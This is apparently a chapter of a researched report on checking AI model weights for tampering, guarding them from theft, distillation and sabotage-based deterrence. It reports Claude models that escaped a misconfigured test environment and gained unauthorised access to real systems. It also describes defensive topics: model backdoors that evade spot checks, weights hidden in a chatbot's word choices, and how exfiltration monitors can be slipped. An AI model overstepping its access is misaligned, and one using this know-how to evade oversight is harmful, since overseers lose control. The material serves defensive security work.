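Repeating a training run to check it can produce different weights even if nobody has interfered. AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition, which affects rounding, can depend on the type of chip, the number of machines and the software version. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so tiny differences can grow. The hashes of the two results will then differ, so the checker has to measure how far apart the weights are and decide how much difference to accept. Untampered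 runs will fail if the tolerance is too small, but an intruder can pass off small changes as rounding if it is too large.

The checker can avoid much of this by using the same kind of chip as the original run and settings that fix the order of the sums, though these settings may slow the work down. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh described another method in 2024. The original run calculates with extra digits, rounds the results at agreed points, and records which way it rounded the close cases so that the checker can round them the same way. They got exact matches on three types of Nvidia chip, but with models far smaller than today's leading ones.

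### Is it the model now running?

An approved model file on a server's disk does not prove that the server is running that model. An intruder who controls the server could load another model and make the server's software report that the approved one is running. Attestation gets the report from a security chip that the rest of the server cannot easily override.

As the server starts, each program computes the hash of the next program before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip hashes this together with the value it already holds and stores the result. Software can add to the stored value but cannot set it back, so a program cannot erase the evidence that it ran. For the report to cover the model, the program that loads the weights must also send their hash.

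A checker then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and its stored value with a secret key that stays inside the chip. The checker compares the value with the one the approved software and weights should produce. The random number stops an intruder from reusing an old signed report. A certificate from the chip's maker shows that the key belongs to a real chip.

The report describes what the server loaded, but an intruder may change the model afterwards. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto altered single bits in a graphics chip's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Changing one bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 per cent to under 1 per cent, while the file on disk stayed intact. Error-correcting memory stopped the changes. An intruder can also exploit a flaw in approved software, which will still have the expected hash.

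Someone who extracts the chip's key can forge the report. Garrett (2026) estimates in *What do we do with keys?* that extracting a key from a TPM, a common type of security chip, would cost at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix used equipment costing under $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and recover keys that sign Intel's attestations. They needed physical access to the server, so the danger is greatest where an intruder has an accomplice in the data centre or has captured the machine.

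A customer who receives neither the files nor an attestation can compare the served model's answers with those of a reference copy, if one is available. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two identical copies will often answer differently. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected several answers to each prompt from both models and tested whether answers from different models differed more than answers from the same one. They found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically different from those of Meta's own weights. A service may have compressed the model or changed its settings, so these differences are not evidence of tampering.

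A developer can run a stricter test by recording the random numbers that the serving machine used. Given the same conversation and random numbers, the reference copy should choose nearly the same words. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that, with 300 tokens of output, this kind of comparison could almost perfectly detect a model compressed to 4 bits. Rounding complicates this test too. In a 2025 experiment, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to the same model 1,000 times with random choice switched off and received 80 different answers. After the company rewrote the software so that the order in which the machine added numbers no longer depended on how many other requests it was handling, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

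Test prompts will probably not contain the trigger of a model backdoor, so the altered model and the reference copy will give the same answers. Replaying real conversations is more likely to reveal the backdoor. If the developer rechecks 1 per cent of conversations at random and the intruder uses the trigger in 100 conversations, there is a 63 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If the intruder uses it in only one, the chance is 1 per cent. Rechecking also requires the developer to keep some users' conversations, which spies could steal. If the reference copy has the same backdoor, the answers will match even when the prompt contains the trigger.

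The table shows which kinds of tampering each method can detect.

| Method | Weights altered after signing | Data or weights altered before signing | Intruder controls the signing step | Server runs another model | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed list of hashes | Yes | No | No | No | Nvidia's published models; uneven elsewhere |
| Safe file format | No; keeps out hidden programs | No | No | No | Usual for openly published models |
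| Provenance records and component lists | Yes, if they include the final hashes | Only changes between recorded steps | Only if other steps have separate keys | No | Common for packages, less so for models |
| Protected reference copy | Yes | Only if made before the change | Yes, if the intruder cannot reach the copy | Only by comparing answers | Developers disclose little |
| Rerunning training | No | Unrecorded changes in the stretches rerun | Only if the training records are sound | No | Mainly research |
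| Attestation | Yes, if it covers the weights | No | No | Yes, if it covers the weights | Available on many server chips; Apple uses it for its AI servers |
| Comparing answers | Only if the prompts reveal it | Only if the reference copy is clean | Only if the reference copy is clean | Usually | Research and occasional outside tests |

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Signatures and attestations are useful only if nobody can work out the secret key behind them. In late 2026, discoveries by AI models raised doubts about some of the mathematics meant to keep such keys secret.

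On 30 November Anthropic reported that its unreleased models had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices. Structured lattices are the basis of ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack does not put ML-DSA signatures at risk in practice. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of outside cryptographers, says the attack would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, even against the smallest version of the standard. The group advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) notes that some users have begun to sign software with ML-DSA, and tells those already using it to do nothing for now.

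On 2 December the NSA said that AI companies had privately told the government about a separate, still unpublished discovery concerning cryptographic methods already in wide use. It urged the operators of national security systems and their suppliers to move to the new standards immediately. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to switch.

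Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. It remains unclear whether the discovery breaks the affected methods or only weakens them, Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. The companies will not publish how they found the weaknesses, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

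Outsiders have had to infer which methods are affected. The NSA told operators to look for signatures that use elliptic curves smaller than P-384, among other types, but still accepted P-384 itself and an older method, RSA, as stopgaps. In a line-by-line reading, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves, chiefly P-256 and the one behind Ed25519 signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst, in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA.

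The next day Google gave Valsorda's reading some support by announcing that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting website certificates that depend on an issuing authority's P-256 key. Chrome will still accept P-256 keys belonging to individual websites. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, takes this difference to mean that an attack is possible but expensive, and so worthwhile only against keys that a great deal depends on. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said he had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA's guidance does not say that anyone has broken or weakened these methods.

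If Valsorda is right, the discovery affects some of the signatures that protect models. Sigstore's tools normally create P-256 keys, Intel's attestations use P-256, and Garrett writes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and one size of RSA. Nvidia's and AMD's attestations use P-384. Someone who could compute a developer's secret key from its public key could alter the weights, sign a new list of hashes and pass the check. There is no public evidence that anyone can do this yet.

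The keys most worth attacking are those that last for years. A Sigstore signer's certificate expires in about ten minutes, so a slow attack on the signer's key would come too late, as long as the keys protecting Sigstore's timestamps and public log remain secure. An attacker who broke those keys could backdate a new signature.

Hashes seem unaffected. The NSA's replacement instructions cover signatures, certificates and key exchange. Its approved list, which Stern (2026) presented at a conference in March, still includes SHA-384 and SHA-512, close relatives of SHA-256. A developer that has stored the chatbot's hashes where an intruder cannot change them can therefore still detect an altered file, even if its signature is forged.

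Replacing a model's signature is also easier than protecting messages that spies have already copied. A sender cannot take back a stolen message once somebody breaks its encryption, but the chatbot's developer can check the model's files against the protected hashes and sign the list again within minutes. Hurst puts one common type of ML-DSA signature at 3,309 bytes, against 64 for P-256, a trivial difference beside 600 gigabytes of weights. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages combining methods that rest on different mathematics. If the serving machine requires two such signatures, a forger has to break both.

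Having several methods to choose from matters because the newer ones may fail too. CyberScoop reported that an Anthropic AI system, working with a human researcher, had halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a signature method NIST was considering as a future standard.

A new signature protects the model only when every machine that loads it stops accepting the old key. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027. An executive order from June 2026 gives the US government's most important systems until 2031 to change their signatures. Equipment with security functions built into its chips may take longer, and the NSA warned that hardware bought without the new protections could be costly to replace later. A drone maker, for example, might have to recall aircraft whose chips cannot check the new signatures.

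## 2024 to 2026: Protecting weights from theft

A hash can reveal changes to a model's weights but not theft, because copying the weights leaves them unchanged. To prevent theft, a developer has to control who can reach the weights and how quickly data can leave the machines that hold them. Developers and their critics often measure this protection on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report.

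### RAND's routes, attackers and levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Four groups describe ordinary hacking: running the attacker's code on the developer's machines, stealing credentials, defeating the system that checks credentials, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers distillation and weaknesses specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software. The other four cover attacks on isolated networks and eavesdropping; attacks through suppliers; physical access; and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. Physical access is the largest group, with seven methods, from leaving a small device in the office to a military takeover.

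Attackers have already used most of these routes, though not necessarily against AI developers. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND advises defending against every group of routes, because a developer that spends heavily on network security is still exposed if a bribed technician can walk out with a disk.

RAND also sorts attackers into five grades by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defines a security level for each grade. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

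| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A second login factor, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
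| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Upload limits built into hardware, encrypted computing, four layers |
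| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The boundary between SL4 and SL5 depends on a government's priorities as well as its skill. RAND estimates that the top states can run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-level ones. A developer at SL4 might therefore keep out an intelligence service that treats it as one target among many, then lose its weights to the same service once the government makes stealing them a priority.

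### How firm the estimates are

RAND based the levels on expert opinion. It interviewed 32 people, according to its description of its methods (its conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, which would have to pay for the measures, and six were government security specialists. RAND asked how feasible, on a scale from 1 to 5, each attack route was for each grade of attacker in a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. It then showed the experts its draft scores and held workshops where they could argue about them.

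RAND's published scores reflect what it calls the "center of mass" of the experts' opinions rather than true averages, because most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND overruled the experts where real cases contradicted them. It rated eight routes as probably infeasible for criminals but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight.

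The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical.

RAND thought the estimates might understate the danger. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the most ambitious state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state.

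### The upload limit

The main difficulty in stealing a model's weights is their size. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a connection that carries a gigabit per second, a thief could copy all of it out in about 4.4 hours. If the developer allows only 10 gigabytes a day to leave the machines that hold the weights, the same theft would take 200 days.

The thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. At half a byte per weight, the file is 500 gigabytes and takes 50 days to send, although the stolen model may work slightly less well. The developer should therefore base the limit on the compressed size. The limit also has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits. If 20 machines each hold a copy of the full-size model and each may send 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls all of them needs only 10 days.

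An intruder who has taken over a server can switch off a limit enforced by software on that server. RAND's SL4 therefore calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it works even if nobody notices the theft.

The limit does little to protect small amounts of data, such as a developer's training code, research notes and passwords, which an attacker could copy out within a day's allowance. It also can't stop someone from carrying out a disk, altering the weights where they are stored, or distilling the model through an ordinary account.

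RAND's experts debated the limit heatedly. Some considered it extremely useful and thought it need not disrupt legitimate work, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. Both views may be right, but for different uses of a model. Ten gigabytes is well over a billion words of plain text, far more than a company's own researchers could read in a day. But if 200 million people each receive 1,000 words a day from a chatbot, their answers total about 1.2 terabytes. The developer can't set the limit below that, and a thief who could use the whole allowance would have the 2-terabyte model in less than two days.

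### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

To steal weights through the data a chatbot is allowed to send out, a thief has to disguise them as answers. Filters can catch long strings of digits or text that makes no sense. They are less likely to catch an intruder who controls the server and hides data in the model's choice of words. If "cold" and "chilly" would both fit a sentence, the choice between them can carry one bit. An accomplice who poses as a customer collects the answers and reassembles the bits.

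Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed detecting weight theft with the same kind of replay that can reveal a swapped model. A separate, trusted machine randomly samples logged conversations. It uses the recorded random numbers behind the model's choices to check which token the model should have produced at each point. This takes less computing time than generating the answers did, because the machine can check all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

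Rounding differences could change an honest server's choice for only about 2 per cent of tokens, so an intruder who wants to avoid notice has to hide the data mainly in those tokens.

The researchers tested the method on four openly available models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real users. For Qwen3-30B, they calculated that an undetected thief could send less than 0.5 per cent of the information the answers could otherwise carry, which would slow the theft by a factor of at least 200. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The calculation assumes the thief uses every choice the checker would accept, so a real theft would probably be slower still.

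The guarantee holds only if the checking machine and its logs are free of intruders, the thief cannot predict which conversations the developer will check, and the weights cannot leave by any other route.

False alarms were a serious problem. Rinberg and colleagues put the false-alarm rate for Qwen3-30B at 0.01 per cent in the body of their paper, though the abstract gives it as less than 1 per cent. If the 0.01 per cent rate applies to each token, 250 honest answers of 300 tokens each would produce seven or eight false alarms.

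*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a simple version of the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues. This version raised the alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It flagged almost every stream of honest answers. It also completely missed one kind of attack, because the intruder chose only among likely words. The comparison is a little harsh, since Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.

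The newer method keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a kind of mismatch that is rare in honest traffic, and falls slightly otherwise. The alarm sounds at 200. If honest traffic continues to resemble the traffic used to set up the method, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. In simulations with four models, the method caught every intruder who did not know the random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged honest traffic.

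An intruder who does know the random numbers is harder to catch, because they can change only those tokens where rounding might have made the same difference. In a test on one model, such an intruder sent 0.03 bits per token and went unnoticed for all 250 answers. At that rate, leaking 2 terabytes would take about 530 trillion tokens. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would need almost a year and a half, even if the intruder controlled every server. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers, so the method protects weights much better than it protects the keys that decrypt them.

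### Isolated networks, encrypted computing and two-person approval

A developer can avoid much of this problem by keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. RAND's SL5 requires this, with an exception for the copies that answer users. A company can therefore isolate a model in training, or one it uses only for research, more easily than a public chatbot.

Isolation also depends on people setting it up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a configuration mistake in another company's test environment let Claude models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. AI agents caused these accidents, and no weights were stolen, but a spy could use the same kind of unplanned connection.

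Encrypted computing, which engineers usually call confidential computing, protects weights even on a machine that an intruder has already entered. The weights stay encrypted on the disk and on the network, so an intruder who copies the disk cannot use them. The chip decrypts them only in memory that other software on the machine cannot read, and it receives the key only after an attestation check confirms that it is running approved software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a promising next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use.

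*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and chipmakers' guarantees do not cover physical attacks on the hardware. An intruder might also be able to reveal the data by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone.

Under two-person approval, no single person can copy the weights or use the keys that protect them. A developer can enforce this by splitting a key between two people so that neither half works alone. This stops a hacker with one stolen account or a single dishonest employee, but not an intruder who takes over the system that checks the approvals.

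Requiring a second approver helps much less when many people can give approval. Suppose a foreign service has a 2 per cent chance of recruiting any one of them, independently of the rest. With 50 people, it has a 64 per cent chance of recruiting at least one and a 26 per cent chance of recruiting at least two. With 10, the chances are 18 per cent and 1.6 per cent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why some of RAND's experts wanted so few people to have access.

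### The SL5 Standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns part of RAND's outline of SL5 into specific requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The people thanked in it include the heads of security at OpenAI and several former heads of security at Google, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The group wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it.

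The first version of the standard, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls. These cover only the parts of SL5 that a company has to begin years in advance, and it would need many ordinary security measures too. Chip makers, for example, have to build in protected memory and a secret identity key before they finalise a design, so a developer that asks for these features after a chip goes on sale has to wait for a later generation. The standard also calls for sealed rooms without windows, entrances with two interlocking doors, and cabinets that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. These are hard to add to a data centre that is already full of running machines.

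The most protected machines sit in what the draft calls weight enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Researchers cannot type in new code and run it there as they normally would, but they can run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. Where the network connects two sites, the data passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose it.

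This arrangement could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, because their machines normally exchange huge amounts of data. The draft lists this as an open question and suggests that sites might exchange their results once a day on disks.

The draft also doesn't cover public chatbots, because its isolated network has no connection to customers. It is intended mainly for a model that does AI research inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a model's value would come mostly from that research, so the company would lose less by keeping it off the internet. That may be true of a future model, but the draft offers little help to a company that needs to sell access to its best model today.

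Companies may also be unable to vet staff fully or block all malicious data. The draft standard sorts staff into five tiers and requires interviews and background checks for those with the most access. Private employers cannot search government intelligence files, so the draft suggests they may need the government's help. It also requires companies to screen all incoming data for poisoned examples and similar attacks, but says the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

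Finally, a company's own security chief would certify that its buildings met the standard. The draft raises the question of whether this is worth much compared with a government inspection. The Pentagon's experience with contractors that vouched for their own security suggests caution.

### Protecting ideas

None of these measures would stop a researcher from telling someone about a new training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore devised a separate set of five levels for protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, and identified 44 ways the insights can leak. These levels supplement RAND's levels for weights, and a company can choose different levels for weights and insights. For example, it could protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought spies were more likely to target the weights.

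The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means telling each person only what their work requires. Levels 1 and 2 are good practice that many leading developers may already follow. At level 3, a company labels its documents by sensitivity, divides its network and sets up a programme to detect dishonest insiders. Levels 4 and 5 involve separate shielded workplaces, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

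Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest security levels to disrupt daily work more when they protect ideas than when they protect weights. A company can keep the weights on a few machines and let researchers use them through a narrow interface, but ideas have to circulate among the people who develop them. If 300 researchers know only their own projects, a spy who recruits one of them learns less, but the researchers also learn less from each other and may not notice that one team has already solved another's problem.

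### Where the companies stand

Anthropic strengthened its protection in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run on staff computers, and a preliminary version of the upload limit. It said the controls were aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors". The safety policy behind them did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. In RAND's terms, Anthropic was therefore aiming for something close to SL3, but without full protection from insiders. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its defences might not stop state hackers.

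Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Google added that one company's precautions would do much less good if its competitors did not take them too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised that April, requires stronger security for models with dangerous abilities but does not use RAND's levels, which makes the two frameworks harder to compare. Both documents describe what the companies intend to do, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much has been done.

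On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), the FT said both companies were "at or just below level three". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3, which seems to be a loose summary of the same report.

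SL3 is the level meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, so a company just below it might have trouble with them as well as with states. However, RAND called its levels rough benchmarks and expected companies to adapt them. It never intended them as an audit standard, so two competent reviewers could place the same company on different sides of SL3.

Anonymous sources are weak evidence for an exact rating. The broader conclusion, that neither company can reliably keep out a capable state, has better support. It fits the limits Anthropic set for its own safeguards and how easily Hacktron's three researchers reached OpenAI's code, though not its weights. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that better protection could also be expensive for the companies.

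### Whether any defence can stop a state

Some of RAND's experts thought that nothing could seriously obstruct a top-priority operation by a leading state. Their view has some support, since RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. If a determined state will get the weights anyway, a developer that slows its research and rebuilds its data centres to prevent the theft will lose time and money as well as the weights.

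Even a state has to choose its targets. If it can run only a few operations at the highest level, and stealing a developer's weights would take one of them, it has to give up something else to steal them. But this argument is easy to overstate. RAND warns against judging a system's security by the price of the tools needed to break in, because a state that already owns those tools can reuse them at little extra cost. Bribing an employee may also cost less than any of these tools.

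Slowing a theft makes a more measurable difference. If the developer's staff had a 1 per cent chance each day of noticing a theft in progress, they would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of catching one that took 4.4 hours, a 39 per cent chance if it took 50 days, and an 87 per cent chance if it took 200 days. If they interrupt the thief halfway, the thief has only part of a model, which will usually not run properly.

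A limit of 10 gigabytes a day could delay a theft long enough for the developer to detect it. Mandiant's median detection time for espionage intrusions is 122 days, which is shorter than the 200 days needed to send the full-size file but longer than the 50 needed for the compressed one. A developer would therefore probably want a stricter limit, along with staff who can cut the connection when an alarm sounds.

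Rinberg and colleagues give another reason to value delay. A model stolen over months or years may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. That would frustrate a competitor that wanted the best model on the market, but it would matter less to a military or intelligence service that wanted a model for one dangerous task, such as finding flaws in software. A model that was good enough for that task when the theft began may still be good enough 200 days later.

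## 2024 to 2026: The dispute over what theft or sabotage would change and who should prevent it

Keeping out a capable state's hackers would cost AI developers a great deal of money and slow their research. Whether that is worth it depends partly on how much a foreign government would gain from a stolen model.

### What a stolen copy would be worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who had complained to its board about security, published the best-known case for alarm in 2024. A company spends years and billions of dollars producing a model's weights, but a rival that copies them can run the model at once, without repeating the work. If the model is good enough to do AI research, the rival can also use it to build the next one. A single theft could therefore let a country that was far behind catch up.

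In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner feared the future theft of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He was not very worried about the models of 2024, and more or less granted that the theft of GPT-4's weights would not matter much. But he thought the algorithmic secrets needed to build AGI were already at risk, because developers were working on them with weak security.

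One objection is that a thief needs chips to run the weights. Suppose an American company runs a model on a million chips, and a foreign agency that steals it has 50,000 similar ones. The agency would get answers of the same quality but only a twentieth as many. That would hold it back if it wanted to supply a whole economy or run thousands of AI research experiments, but would matter much less if it wanted to find a few dozen flaws in an enemy's software.

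Models also become outdated quickly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. If so, copying the newest American model would save China about six months. But they also thought that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and that the theft could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind.

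Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that once AI can do AI research without people, progress could become so fast that a lead of a few months turns into an overwhelming advantage. A model stolen at that point could be worth far more than one stolen in 2024. This part of the argument depends on a forecast about fully automated research that past thefts cannot test.

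Gilli and Gilli argue that a weapon's blueprint is of little use to a country without the industry to build from it. This applies only partly to model weights, which are closer to a finished machine because they work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable chips. But weights do not show how the developer chose its data or which experiments failed. Unless thieves could use the stolen model to work these things out, they would still have to learn how to train its successor.

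### Distillation and open models as cheaper routes

A foreign government can download many capable models for free. The hackers whom Unit 42 linked to Chinese intelligence collection in 2026 used two of them, GLM and DeepSeek. The hackers broke into several organisations without a stolen American model, though one might have found better attacks.

Distillation can bring a rival closer to the best models. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development and said it had made their work significantly faster and cheaper. They said Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026.

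According to the agencies, the companies spread their questions over several services and intermediaries. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies also tested whether a developer had deliberately degraded the answers.

A single developer may miss a campaign spread out this way. If 20,000 accounts sent 10 million questions over 50 days, each would average 10 a day, which looks like ordinary use. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. They also advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation. The altered answers could also mislead an honest customer whom the developer wrongly suspects.

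The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the final training run.

Part of the agencies' account cannot be right as written. They say that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 by distilling a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. DeepSeek later updated its models, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns into one. The accusation may still be true, but the error is a reason to want the underlying evidence.

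China's foreign ministry called the US claims "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that distillation was a neutral, commonly used technique, that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and that the United States wanted to protect a monopoly in computing power. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but said China was willing to hold talks on AI.

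Distillation is common, as both the ministry and the American agencies acknowledge. The agencies object to evading restrictions and breaking terms of use. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, whereas American developers generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. In Xinhua's report, the spokesperson does not address the alleged use of intermediaries.

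If distillation works as well as the agencies say, stealing the weights of a model already on sale would add less to a rival's abilities than Aschenbrenner's argument suggests. Distillation would not help a rival copy a model the developer keeps to itself, because the rival could not query it. Theft would therefore bring the largest gain when a developer has an unreleased model far better than anything it sells, especially one it uses for AI research.

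### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that feared falling behind could also try to stop its rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, and that if the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would see a threat to their survival in either case. Rivals could also sabotage the work, because leading AI projects depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. A state that tried to get superintelligence first should therefore expect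 sabotage, which should discourage it from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike that doctrine, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The proposed sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on a rival, which could include stealing the rival's weights. It might then secretly tamper with training data or slow a training run, and later openly attack a data centre's power or cooling. Missile strikes would be among the last steps. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what would provoke each step. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a bid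 for dominance.

That advice conflicts with the goal of SL5, the security level meant to stop most top-priority state operations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the arrangement needs security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for other states to watch and sabotage them. On RAND's scale, that would mean stopping at about SL3 or SL4. A developer would struggle to keep its defences at that level, since a weakness left open for one government may also let in another government or a capable gang.

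### Whether states could see the danger in time

The threat works only if a government knows when a rival is getting close to smarter-than-human AI. According to *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a central assumption is that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of progress before such AI exists.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that outsiders could reliably recognise such a stage. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he notes that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could also raise a false alarm. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might mistake the stockpile for a race to superintelligence.

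False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one foreign project in 50 is close to superintelligence. If analysts recognise 90 per cent of such projects but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the others, fewer than one alarm in six will be correct. These figures are invented, but a rare danger produces this problem even when the analysts are quite good.

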